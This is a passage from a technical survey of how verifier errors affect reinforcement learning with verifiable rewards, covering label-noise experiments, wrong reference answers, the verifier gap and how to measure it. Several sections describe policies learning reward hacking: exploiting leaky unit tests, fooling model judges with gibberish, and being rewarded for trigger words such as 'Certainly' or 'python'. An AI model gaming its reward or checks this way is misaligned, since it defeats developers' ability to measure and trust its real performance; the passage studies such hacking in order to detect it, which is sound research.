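| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

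With up to 20% injected label noise, the observed loss in accuracy is tiny, although the data would also fit a real loss of nearly 3 points. The intervals cover only random variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from having just 90 validation problems, which all runs share.

Flipping results within a group did more harm than flipping whole grids at the same rate. With 10% of programs flipped separately, the best score fell by 3.6 points for Qwen3 8B and 3.9 for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer. With 10% of individual test results flipped, it fell by 4.6 and 3.0 points. Flipping 10% of whole grids lowered the best score by less than 1 point. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the direction was the same for both models.

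Part of the reason probably lies in prompts that the policy has already mastered. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are right. If the training program flips the whole group, all 16 rewards change from 1 to 0, so every advantage is still 0 and the policy learns nothing false. If it flips each program's verdict separately with a probability of 10%, 81% of such groups contain at least one flip. When exactly one right program fails, its advantage is close to −4. These penalties fall on right answers at random and should roughly cancel over many updates, but they make each update noisier. Groups in which every program is right were presumably common late in training, when the clean policy passed about nine tests in ten.

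Lv and colleagues (2025) corrupted rewards by question, giving every response to a chosen question the wrong verdict. They trained with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each response with a second network's estimate instead of with a group of responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% on clean rewards. At 50% it failed to learn, as expected when J is 0.

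The Llama-3.1-8B policy that collapsed at 30% flips comes from the same study. The MBPP experiments by Plesner and colleagues suggest that this model may be fragile in reinforcement learning even without noise. Its best scores under whole-grid flips ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, close to the clean runs' best of 0.658, but the clean runs fell to 0.505 by the end of training. A model that gets worse when trained on correct rewards may need little noise to collapse, though this is only a hint because the tasks and algorithms differ.

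### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer causes the same grading error every time training returns to that prompt. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied an especially harmful case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on problems whose reference answers were the model's own wrong answers.

The labels came from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, which had reported that training on these wrong labels brought the model within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang first checked whether the labels were really wrong and found that eight in a sample of 20 were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using the Math-Verify library, and asked GPT-5 to judge the labels that did not match. They removed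 the 16.4% of labels that this process found to be correct. Some of these were second solutions to problems with several valid answers, and others were in a notation that the original checker could not match.

Eight out of 20 is well above 16.4%, so the process may have missed some correct labels. But a manual review of 100 of the judge's final decisions found no mistakes, and any correct labels that remained would make the noise look less harmful than it is.

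Trained on the 12,769 remaining problems, all with wrong labels, the model scored 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 below on AIME and 8.5 below on AMC. AIME and AMC are two sets of American competition problems. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong and right labels, the average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. They do not report how many training runs each figure is based on, which matters most for the smaller losses.

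The wrong labels are harmful because they match mistakes the policy already tends to make. J on a prompt with a wrong reference is −f, and labels taken from the policy's own errors make f large. Average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones because the policy reproduced its old mistakes more easily than it produced the right answers. The run on wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then declined, while the clean run improved until about step 600.

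The policy trained entirely on wrong labels still did slightly better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. When each had several attempts, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's, so it had become more consistent without being able to solve more problems.

Accuracy fell even further when Zhu and Kang replaced the references with random whole numbers, to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Few rollouts match a random number, so most groups should give the policy no training signal, and the rare match almost always reinforces a wrong answer.

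To test the effect of naturally occurring errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with reference SQL queries. They reviewed 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%), with one author proposing each correction and another verifying it. They then trained five open models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and corrected examples. The models trained on the original examples had accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set.

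This experiment is the closest to what a developer would face, since human annotators made the errors and the five models come from four families. Its results still call for caution because many of BIRD's errors stem from ambiguous questions. If the people who corrected the training and test sets resolved the ambiguities in similar ways, models trained on the corrected data would benefit from that similarity as well as from the removal of plain errors.

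Changing the training algorithm did little to reduce the loss in accuracy. With half the mathematics labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, DAPO and Cai and colleagues' correction for known error rates. All finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the gap between these losses and the milder results to the kind of noise. The milder results came from random flips, while the losses came from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. The distinction is sound, but repeated errors alone do not explain the losses. The leaky unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also repeated the same errors on every visit, yet they inflated the training reward without changing held-out accuracy. A leaky test suite still passes every correct program, so J cannot fall below zero as it does with a wrong reference.

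### Gains that do not need correct verdicts

Some models improve under almost any reward, which can make training look more tolerant of noise than it is. In the random-reward experiment by Shao and colleagues mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points. By these figures, only 7.7 points of the gain depended on correct verdicts. A noisy run that finished 4 points below the clean one would keep 86% of the total gain but lose about half of those 7.7 points.

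One explanation for the gains from random rewards is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave language models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. If a model has partly memorised a benchmark, training may raise its score just by making it more likely to produce what it remembers. Consistent with this, the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, and only correct rewards produced stable improvement on an uncontaminated benchmark.

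Shao and colleagues instead argue that the gains arise because clipping favours responses to which the model already assigns high probability. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these include reasoning written in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from the same random rewards or got worse. A third group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal. They found gains in some non-Qwen models and attribute them to the strength of the starting model. These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they do not settle what causes the gains.

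Models can also gain accuracy by learning to format their answers. Zhu and Kang trained a model with a reward of 1 for any response that put an answer in a box, right or wrong. The model trained entirely on wrong labels did no better than this one, and on some benchmarks it scored up to 5.6 points lower. Its entire gain over the untrained model could therefore have come from learning the format.

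The MBPP results are similarly complicated because Plesner and colleagues gave a penalty of −0.25 to any response without a code block and never flipped this penalty. Even with half of all groups flipped, when the test results carry no information on average, the best score averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 at the start, though these runs were unstable and the average had dropped to about 0.35 by the end. Early in training, many responses ran out of space before they reached any code, so part of the improvement at every noise level may come from learning to finish. Lv and colleagues' policy probably also learned a good deal about presenting answers, since it started at only 4.82% on MATH-500.

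Zhu and Kang claim that earlier findings of robustness are invalid because the supposedly wrong labels included right ones. This is a fair objection to the wrong-label experiments, but it probably explains only part of the difference in results. In their own mixtures, the average loss grew by about 8 points as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%. At that rate, having 16.4% correct labels would reduce the loss by roughly 1.5 points, but the losses on MATH-500 differed by more than 4 points (9 in their experiment and under 5 in the earlier one). Other differences between the two set-ups must account for the rest. The objection also does not apply to the random-reward result, because random rewards use no labels.

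The experiments by Rad and colleagues are less open to this doubt, since their policy gained only 0.6 points when J was 0. Most studies lack such a safeguard. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. A convincing test of noise tolerance would include a run with random rewards and a benchmark newer than the model.

### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

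Researchers disagree about which kind of random error does more harm. Rad and colleagues conclude from their two runs at J = 0.3 that false positives are more dangerous, but the difference is about eight of the 594 test problems. In the GSM8K experiments in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, however, accuracy fell faster as false negatives increased than as false positives did, and the paper recommends reducing false negatives first.

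Both could be right, since the learning equation predicts that, at equal J, false positives harm weak policies more than false negatives do, and that the reverse holds for strong policies. The policies trained on Python problems never solved more than about a fifth of them. GSM8K is much easier, and if the policies there spent most of their training above 50% accuracy, false negatives should have harmed them more. This is a conjecture, which could be tested directly by injecting both kinds of error at the same J into easy and hard prompts and tracking each set separately.

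Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of false-negative and false-positive rates on MBPP, but their design cannot show which type of error harms accuracy more. They made one random draw for false negatives and another for false positives, and applied each to the whole group. If only the false-negative draw triggers an error, every passed test counts as failed and all the rewards become 0. If only the false-positive draw does, every failed test counts as passed and all the rewards become 1. In both cases, all rewards in the group are equal and provide no training signal about correctness, so swapping the two rates should make no difference.

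Comparing runs with the false-positive and false-negative rates swapped shows how much a single run's score depends on chance. When the two rates were 50% and 5%, the run with more false negatives scored 1.8 points higher, but when they were 50% and 15%, it scored 2.6 points lower. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper by Plesner and colleagues as advising developers to prioritise precision (avoiding false positives), but Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general preference.

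Gupta and Joshi also state as a general finding that false positives reduce final accuracy more than false negatives at equal J. For random errors, this claim rests only on the experiment with Python problems, and their survey contains a case where false negatives did lasting harm. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, an OLMo model finished at a lower accuracy when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Developers have a stronger reason to worry about false positives when the policy can exploit them.

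### Weaker model verifiers in place of random flips

Some experiments replace artificial flips with a language model's own mistakes. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, using another model to predict whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, about 3 points below clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge it was 0.704, a loss of almost 20 points. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one also accepted many more that failed. There was only one run per judge, and the judges differ in more than their error rates, so we can't tell which property of the smaller judge caused the larger loss. That loss was still far larger than any the researchers saw with 10% random flips.

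*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, covers medical, legal and financial questions, where no program can check the answer. A model verifier instead marks each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted total is the reward. The group trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with up to 12 different verifiers. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained policies.

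Cheap verifiers did well on average. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the verifier scored 1.0 point below those trained with the best verifier in each setting. Choosing the cheapest verifier that agreed with the leading models on at least 80% of verdicts led to an average shortfall of 2.7 points. Both approaches cut the estimated cost of grading by about 99% compared with using the leading models. Some individual losses were larger. On one set of medical questions, the cheapest choice fell 6.2 points short and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

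This comparison does not fully support the paper's title. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues never trained a policy with one of the three leading models as its verifier, so they had no equivalent of a clean run to show how much the verifiers' errors reduced final accuracy. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies had done. The leading models are not a strict oracle either, because they may share biases with the cheaper verifiers.

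A verifier's agreement with the leading models was a poor guide to its ranking, but it did help to identify very bad verifiers. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect agreement. LFM2 24B, with an F1 of 0.54 on the hard medical questions, left the smallest policy well below its untrained score. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in another study, where judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse and those with 92% or more improved it.

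Among better verifiers, F1 was only loosely related to the trained policy's score. F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them. An error that shifts a whole group's rewards equally also lowers F1 but has no effect under GRPO. The researchers also measured F1 on a fixed set of responses, and a policy's responses may come to differ from these as it trains. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma's verdicts scored 0.34, among the best, while the one trained with verdicts from Qwen3 8B, its own starting model, finished below its untrained score.

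## How to compute and read the verifier gap

A verifier's error rates can shift as the policy changes, so developers measure the verifier gap, g = m − a, on the policy's own responses at intervals during training.

### Proxy and gold reward curves

The method comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy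 and the gold model.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(α − β log d), where α and β depend on the proxy. Here d measures how far the trained policy has moved from the initial one, and is the square root of the KL divergence between them. Gao and colleagues read the gap between the two scores as a sign of how much the policy was exploiting the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization more narrowly, as the part of the curve where true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

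Gao and colleagues also considered whether noise alone could make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for favourable noise. If the two have equal variance, the expected gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score. The gap widens, but the gold score keeps rising, so its fall in the experiments must have had another cause. They mainly suspected that optimisation had moved the policy towards responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

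With random flips of a pass/fail verdict, the gap shrinks as the policy improves. The training program redraws the flip every time it scores a response, so optimisation can't select for the noise as it can in the reward-model example, where the noise is a fixed property of each response.

Reward-model scores also have no natural zero. Gao and colleagues shifted both scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, which made the gap zero before training. Pass rates don't need this shift, so with a pass/fail verifier the gap before training is informative.

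### The gap as a difference between two kinds of error

When both checks score the same responses, every response belongs in one of four cells. If the oracle is always right, the cells have these shares:

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right response | a(1 − n) | a·n |
| Wrong response | (1 − a)f | (1 − a)(1 − f) |

The mean reward m is the sum of the first column, and the accuracy a is the sum of the first row. Both sums contain the right responses that pass, so this cell cancels in the subtraction:

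g = m − a = (1 − a)f − a·n

The gap is therefore the share of all responses that wrongly pass minus the share that wrongly fail. If f and n are fixed, it equals f − (f + n)a, which falls steadily as accuracy rises. The table shows this for the verifier in the earlier worked examples and for the two verifiers for which Gupta and Joshi report error rates on MATH-500.

| Verifier | g at a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
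|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (f = 0.1, n = 0.2) | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| Rule-based checker (f = 0, n = 0.104) | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Language-model judge (f = 0.336, n = 0.162) | +0.29 | +0.19 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

A noisy verifier can therefore understate the accuracy of a good policy. With a false-positive rate of f = 0.1 and a false-negative rate of n = 0.2, raising accuracy from 30% to 80% raises the mean reward only from 0.31 to 0.66, a gain of 35 points instead of 50. A negative gap is normal for a rule-based maths checker, which almost never passes a wrong answer.

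The sign of the gap is weak evidence of hacking. The language-model judge has a gap of +0.29 when the policy is right 10% of the time, because the other 90% of responses are wrong and the judge passes a third of them. Changes in the gap during training are more informative.

### When reward rises without accuracy

With fixed error rates, m = f + J·a, so reward changes only when accuracy does. If the rates can also change, a small change in reward has three parts:

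dm = J·da + (1 − a)·df − a·dn

The first part comes from the change in accuracy, the second from the change in the false positive rate, and the third from the change in the false negative rate. The equation also holds exactly between two distant checkpoints if you use the averages of J and a at those checkpoints.

If J is positive and accuracy is flat or falling, the first part is zero or negative, so reward can rise only if f has risen or n has fallen. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any training algorithm. If reward rises but accuracy doesn't, the verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses must have changed, even if nobody has modified the verifier.

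A rise in f means that the verifier accepts more of the policy's wrong responses, which is what reward hacking produces. A fall in n means that it accepts more of the right ones, usually because the policy has learned the format the verifier requires. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that began answering in Chinese when the verifier rejected English, and others that learned to put their answers in a box to satisfy Math-Verify. These policies earned more reward without necessarily solving more problems, but the extra reward went to right answers.

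The gap alone cannot separate the two cases. In this example, a policy starts with 50% accuracy and then changes in one of three ways:

| | a | f | n | m | g | Share of rewarded responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 11% |
| False positives rise | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 27% |
| False negatives vanish | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 9% |
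| False positives rise and accuracy falls | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 | +0.22 | 48% |

The second and third rows have the same reward, accuracy and gap, but only the second involves more false positives. Learning the format lowers n, which can never lift the gap above (1 − a)f. With a rule-based checker whose f is close to zero, a fall in n can therefore raise a negative gap to about zero at most. If the gap becomes clearly positive with such a checker, false positives must be responsible.

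A rising gap is also weak evidence of hacking if the reward is falling. If f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, and a policy's accuracy drops from 80% to 30% for an unrelated reason, its reward falls from 0.66 to 0.31 and the gap rises from −0.14 to +0.01, even though the verifier's error rates haven't changed. Inferring a change in error rates requires reward to rise while accuracy does not. It also requires a positive J, so the inference fails on prompts with wrong reference answers.

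Even a real rise in the average f can occur without any tests becoming easier to exploit, because f is an average over prompts. Suppose half the prompts have leaky tests that pass 50% of wrong programs, the other half have perfect tests, and the policy is right 20% of the time on both. Training then raises accuracy to 40% on the prompts with perfect tests and lowers it to zero on the leaky ones. Overall accuracy is still 20%, but the mean reward rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and f from 25% to 31%. The leaky tests still pass 50% of wrong programs, and reward on those prompts has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50. The average f has risen only because more of the wrong programs are now on leaky prompts.

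Calculating the rates separately for different groups of prompts exposes this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives on tasks that an audit before training had flagged as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

### The share of rewarded responses that are wrong

A more direct measure of what the policy is learning from is the share of rewarded responses that are wrong:

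h = (1 − a)f / m

The gap can be zero even when h is large, because false positives and false negatives cancel. With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, the gap is exactly zero when the policy is right a third of the time, yet one in five rewarded responses is wrong. A very small gap is ambiguous for the same reason. Huang and colleagues report that the gap stayed below 0.004 throughout a run that used xVerify-3B-Ia as the verifier, a net difference of fewer than four responses per 1,000. That alone could mean that the verifier made almost no errors or that its two kinds of error were about equally common, although its strong results against deliberately misleading answers favour the first explanation.

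The share h also distinguishes hacking from format learning. In the example above, it rises from 11% to 27% when false positives increase and falls to 9% when false negatives vanish. Measuring h requires fewer oracle checks than measuring the gap, because the oracle needs to check only the responses that passed. However, accuracy and n remain unknown unless the oracle also checks the responses that failed.

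Like the gap, h depends on accuracy. With f = 0.1 and n = 0.2, it falls from 23% to 3% as accuracy rises from 30% to 80%. A rise in n also raises h, because fewer right responses are rewarded. But if h and m both rise while accuracy does not fall, then f must have risen, because h·m equals (1 − a)f, the share of all responses that wrongly pass. Publishing the counts in all four cells lets readers calculate all of these measures.

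*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that h, the share of false positives it calls "FP mass", stayed flat or fell. In the main model, h averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The paper also gives 8.8% for the whole run, and another of its statistics implies about 18%, so the flat trend is more reliable than any single value.

### Taking the measurement

At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training prompts, generated responses, scored them with GPT-4o as the oracle, and compared this score with the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study report an oracle score beside the training reward, along with the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

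The comparison is cleanest when both checks score the same responses. The reward in a training log is a poor substitute for m, because it averages over successive versions of the policy and may include other terms, such as a penalty for long responses. Subtracting accuracy on a held-out benchmark from the logged reward is worse, because the difference also includes the generalization gap, which is how much better the policy does on its training prompts than on new ones.

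The prompts and sampling settings should also stay the same across checkpoints. Harder prompts, a lower temperature, or a longer length limit can change accuracy and the mix of wrong responses without any training.

Measuring the policy before training shows which errors it started with. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images and saw reward rise while the oracle's score fell. These curves alone could not show whether training had created the failures or left old ones in place, so they compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The oracle classed a larger share of responses as hacking among those whose reward had risen than among all responses. They concluded that training was creating new failures.

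The comparison is useful, but it does not quite establish that conclusion because it checks that a response's reward rose without checking that the earlier response was good. If a model gave a bad answer before training and a bad answer with a higher reward afterwards, the comparison would count this as a new failure. A stricter test would count the prompts that the starting model answered correctly but the trained model is rewarded for answering incorrectly.

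*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared trained policies with a baseline of untrained models and found that the errors that earned reward in training were mostly present beforehand. The paper took 11 persistent leaks, each with a characteristic wrong output, and sampled programs from the untrained models. For 9 of the 11, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed the leaky tests as it was in the trained policies.

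The most informative comparison is a control run with a cleaner verifier. The developer trains the same starting model on the same prompts, with the same random seeds and amount of compute, but rewards it with the oracle or a stricter check. The original verifier also scores the control policy's responses, but these scores don't affect training. If f rises just as much in the control, the faulty reward did not cause the rise. One other possible cause is that a better policy makes subtler mistakes, which are harder for any checker to catch.

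*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used a control of this kind, rewarded by about a hundred extra tests per task instead of about three, and found that leaky tests inflated reward by 8.37 points without measurably changing held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy was 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so the result does not rule out larger effects in longer runs.

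### Sampling error

A measured gap can be pure chance. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 independent responses, of which 50 wrongly pass and 30 wrongly fail. Each wrong pass adds 1 to the difference between the two totals, each wrong failure subtracts 1, and the other 920 responses add nothing. The gap is therefore 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, or 2 points. Its standard error is

√((0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0089

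and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 1.7 points. The data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7 points.

The margin is this small only because both checks scored the same responses. If the developer had measured reward on one set of 1,000 responses and accuracy on another, with both near 50%, the margin would have been about 4.4 points. Getting the smaller margin that way would have taken more than six times as many responses. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues for comparing two models on the same questions for the same reason, and finds that a controlled experiment can then detect differences several times smaller.

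Independence matters just as much, and it fails when the responses come in groups. In a second paper on verifier errors, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, took 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model and measured how strongly errors clustered by prompt. The correlation was 0.53. The effective number of independent responses in a group of eight is then

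8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

At that correlation, 1,000 responses, eight for each of 125 prompts, carry about as much information as 212 independent ones. The margin on the 2-point gap grows from 1.7 to about 3.8 points, so the gap is no longer distinguishable from zero. Xin cautions that the clustering may partly reflect differences in difficulty between prompts, but the loss of precision is the same whatever the cause. Errors hardly clustered for answers with units, but the correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots.

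One response to each of 1,000 prompts is therefore better than eight to each of 125. If a developer takes several responses per prompt, a standard remedy is to estimate the margin by resampling prompts, keeping all of each prompt's responses together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with groups of paraphrased questions. Standard errors that account for this kind of clustering can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it, according to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited in *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations.

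Changes in the gap are harder to measure than the gap itself. If each checkpoint has a margin of 1.7 points and its own independent sample, the difference between two checkpoints has a margin of about 2.5 points. A developer who inspects 20 checkpoints should also expect about one of them to fall outside its 95% interval by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a safeguard, a null test on two samples from the same model. A developer can apply it here by measuring the gap twice at one checkpoint, with fresh responses each time. Any difference between the two results is noise, so it indicates how large a change between checkpoints must be to distinguish it from noise.

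These margins don't account for differences between training runs. A run with another random seed might never produce the same exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* ran five seeds for each reward and based its intervals on the variation across those seeds.

A sample of 1,000 responses can also miss an exploit that is still rare. If one response in 1,000 contains the exploit, the sample will include no examples of it 37% of the time. A small gap before training therefore does not guarantee that the policy has nothing to exploit.

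### When the oracle is wrong

The formulas so far assume a perfect oracle. Suppose instead that the oracle has its own false positive rate f_o and false negative rate n_o, with J_o = 1 − f_o − n_o. The accuracy it reports is then

measured accuracy = f_o + J_o · a

An oracle that marks 3% of correct answers wrong and 3% of wrong answers correct will measure 78.2% accuracy for a policy whose true accuracy is 80%. Even a perfect training verifier would appear to have a gap of 1.8 points, almost as large as the gap in the sampling example. At a true accuracy of 20%, the same oracle measures 21.8%, so the false gap is −1.8 points.

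Mistaken rejections by the oracle affect h especially strongly, because they make properly rewarded responses look like false positives. They are one reason only about half of the apparent false positives in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* were actually wrong. For the main model, the share confirmed as wrong was 68.8% under the first version of the audit's rules. It fell to 47.6% (95% interval 36% to 61%) as the reviewer identified more cases where the extra tests or the test conditions were at fault.

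If the oracle's error rates are known, the developer can estimate true accuracy as (measured accuracy − f_o) / J_o. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from a set of responses that people have also labelled, and gives confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty from that set. Dividing by J_o magnifies any error in the estimated rates, so the correction works best when the oracle is already accurate.

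It can also mislead when the oracle's error rates differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for a Gemma judge on two models' answers. On mathematics questions, J was 0.67 for one model and 0.64 for the other, but on biology questions it was 0.53 and 0.18. In one subject, applying the same error rates to both models made the worse model appear better with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

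The oracle's error rates may differ less between two checkpoints from one run than between two unrelated models, because the checkpoints are more alike. But training favours responses that pass the verifier, and some of the features that fool the verifier may also fool the oracle. Error rates measured on responses from before training may therefore not hold at the end, so a developer should label fresh responses from both checkpoints. Huang and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-4o and people, but they measured it on a fixed dataset of ordinary responses. That agreement may not hold in a run where the policy has learned to send a lone brace or a page of gibberish.

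Errors that the verifier and the oracle share are harder to correct. Suppose both start out perfect on the policy's responses, and accuracy is 50%. The policy then learns to change some of its wrong responses, amounting to 20% of all responses, into wrong responses that both accept. Reward and measured accuracy rise to 70%, so the gap stays at zero, while true accuracy is still 50%. If the oracle instead catches three quarters of these misleading responses, the gap is 15 points rather than the true 20. Shared errors shrink a positive gap, so a wide gap is still evidence of trouble, but a narrow one offers little reassurance when the verifier and the oracle are similar.

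Language models that judge responses tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges. They also describe policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings.

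An oracle is less likely to share the verifier's mistakes if it works differently, for example if the verifier is a language model and the oracle is a thorough set of tests. Human labels also help if they cover responses on which the verifier and oracle agree as well as those on which they disagree. Labeling only the disagreements would catch most of the oracle's separate mistakes but none of the shared ones. Xin had people label a sample that included both responses on which several rule-based checkers all agreed and responses on which they differed. Small samples still leave considerable doubt. If a reader finds no wrong answers among 100 responses that passed both checks, up to about 3% of such responses could still be wrong.

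## How a policy learns to trigger verifier errors

Most exploits start when a wrong response passes the verifier by chance. Training then makes similar responses more common, so f rises even though the verifier hasn't changed.

Training reinforces right answers in the same way as false passes, so the two compete. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyzes the simplest case, a single prompt with three possible responses: a right one, a wrong one that passes, and a wrong one that fails. The policy has one parameter for each response. Training raises the parameters of both passing responses, each in proportion to how often the policy already gives that response, so the more common one increases its lead. The table applies this rule to two policies that start with the same reward.

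| | Right (a) | Wrong but passes | Wrong and fails | Reward (m) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer ahead: start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Middle | 80% | 13% | 7% | 93% | 67% |
| Late | 90% | 8% | 2% | 98% | 83% |
| False pass ahead: start | 10% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 22% |
| Middle | 13% | 80% | 7% | 93% | 92% |
| Late | 8% | 90% | 2% | 98% | 98% |

Reward follows the same path for both policies, but accuracy reaches 90% for the first and 8% for the second. The false positive rate (f) rises for both, because training removes the wrong responses that the verifier rejects and leaves the ones it accepts. f can therefore rise even as a policy improves. The share of rewarded responses that are wrong (h) falls from 33% to 8% for the first policy and rises from 67% to 92% for the second.

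The example uses plain gradient ascent. On a single prompt, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change how fast the policy moves but not the path it follows. In a real language model, though, responses share parameters, so reinforcing one feature also reinforces whatever the model tends to write along with it.

### Triggers planted in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues studied this by planting triggers in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They also scored the rollouts with the exact verifier to track accuracy and both error rates throughout training. Afterwards, they tested each policy on 500 more problems.

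| Verifier used in training | Qwen pass@1 | OLMo pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with the "python" trigger lowered the policy's pass@1 from 20.6% to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi write that it fell from 85.6%, but that is the score of a separate run with the exact verifier. The policy therefore lost most of the ability it had before training and also missed the gain that clean training would have brought. With 16 attempts per problem, the final Qwen policy solved only 4% of the problems, while the untrained model solved 86%.

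The two words had different effects because training reinforced the whole pattern of writing in which each word usually appeared, not just the word itself. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of a response and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Policies rewarded for "python" began writing code, followed by an invented output.

Policies trained with "Certainly" stopped improving because nearly every response eventually contained the word and passed, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. The same thing happened when the verifier accepted approximate answers. By about step 50 its f was close to 1, and accuracy levelled off.

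Part of the rise to the 64.3% plateau could also come from the policy becoming more consistent, without getting better at arithmetic. The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6% when sampled at a temperature of 1, but 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6, which makes sampling less random.

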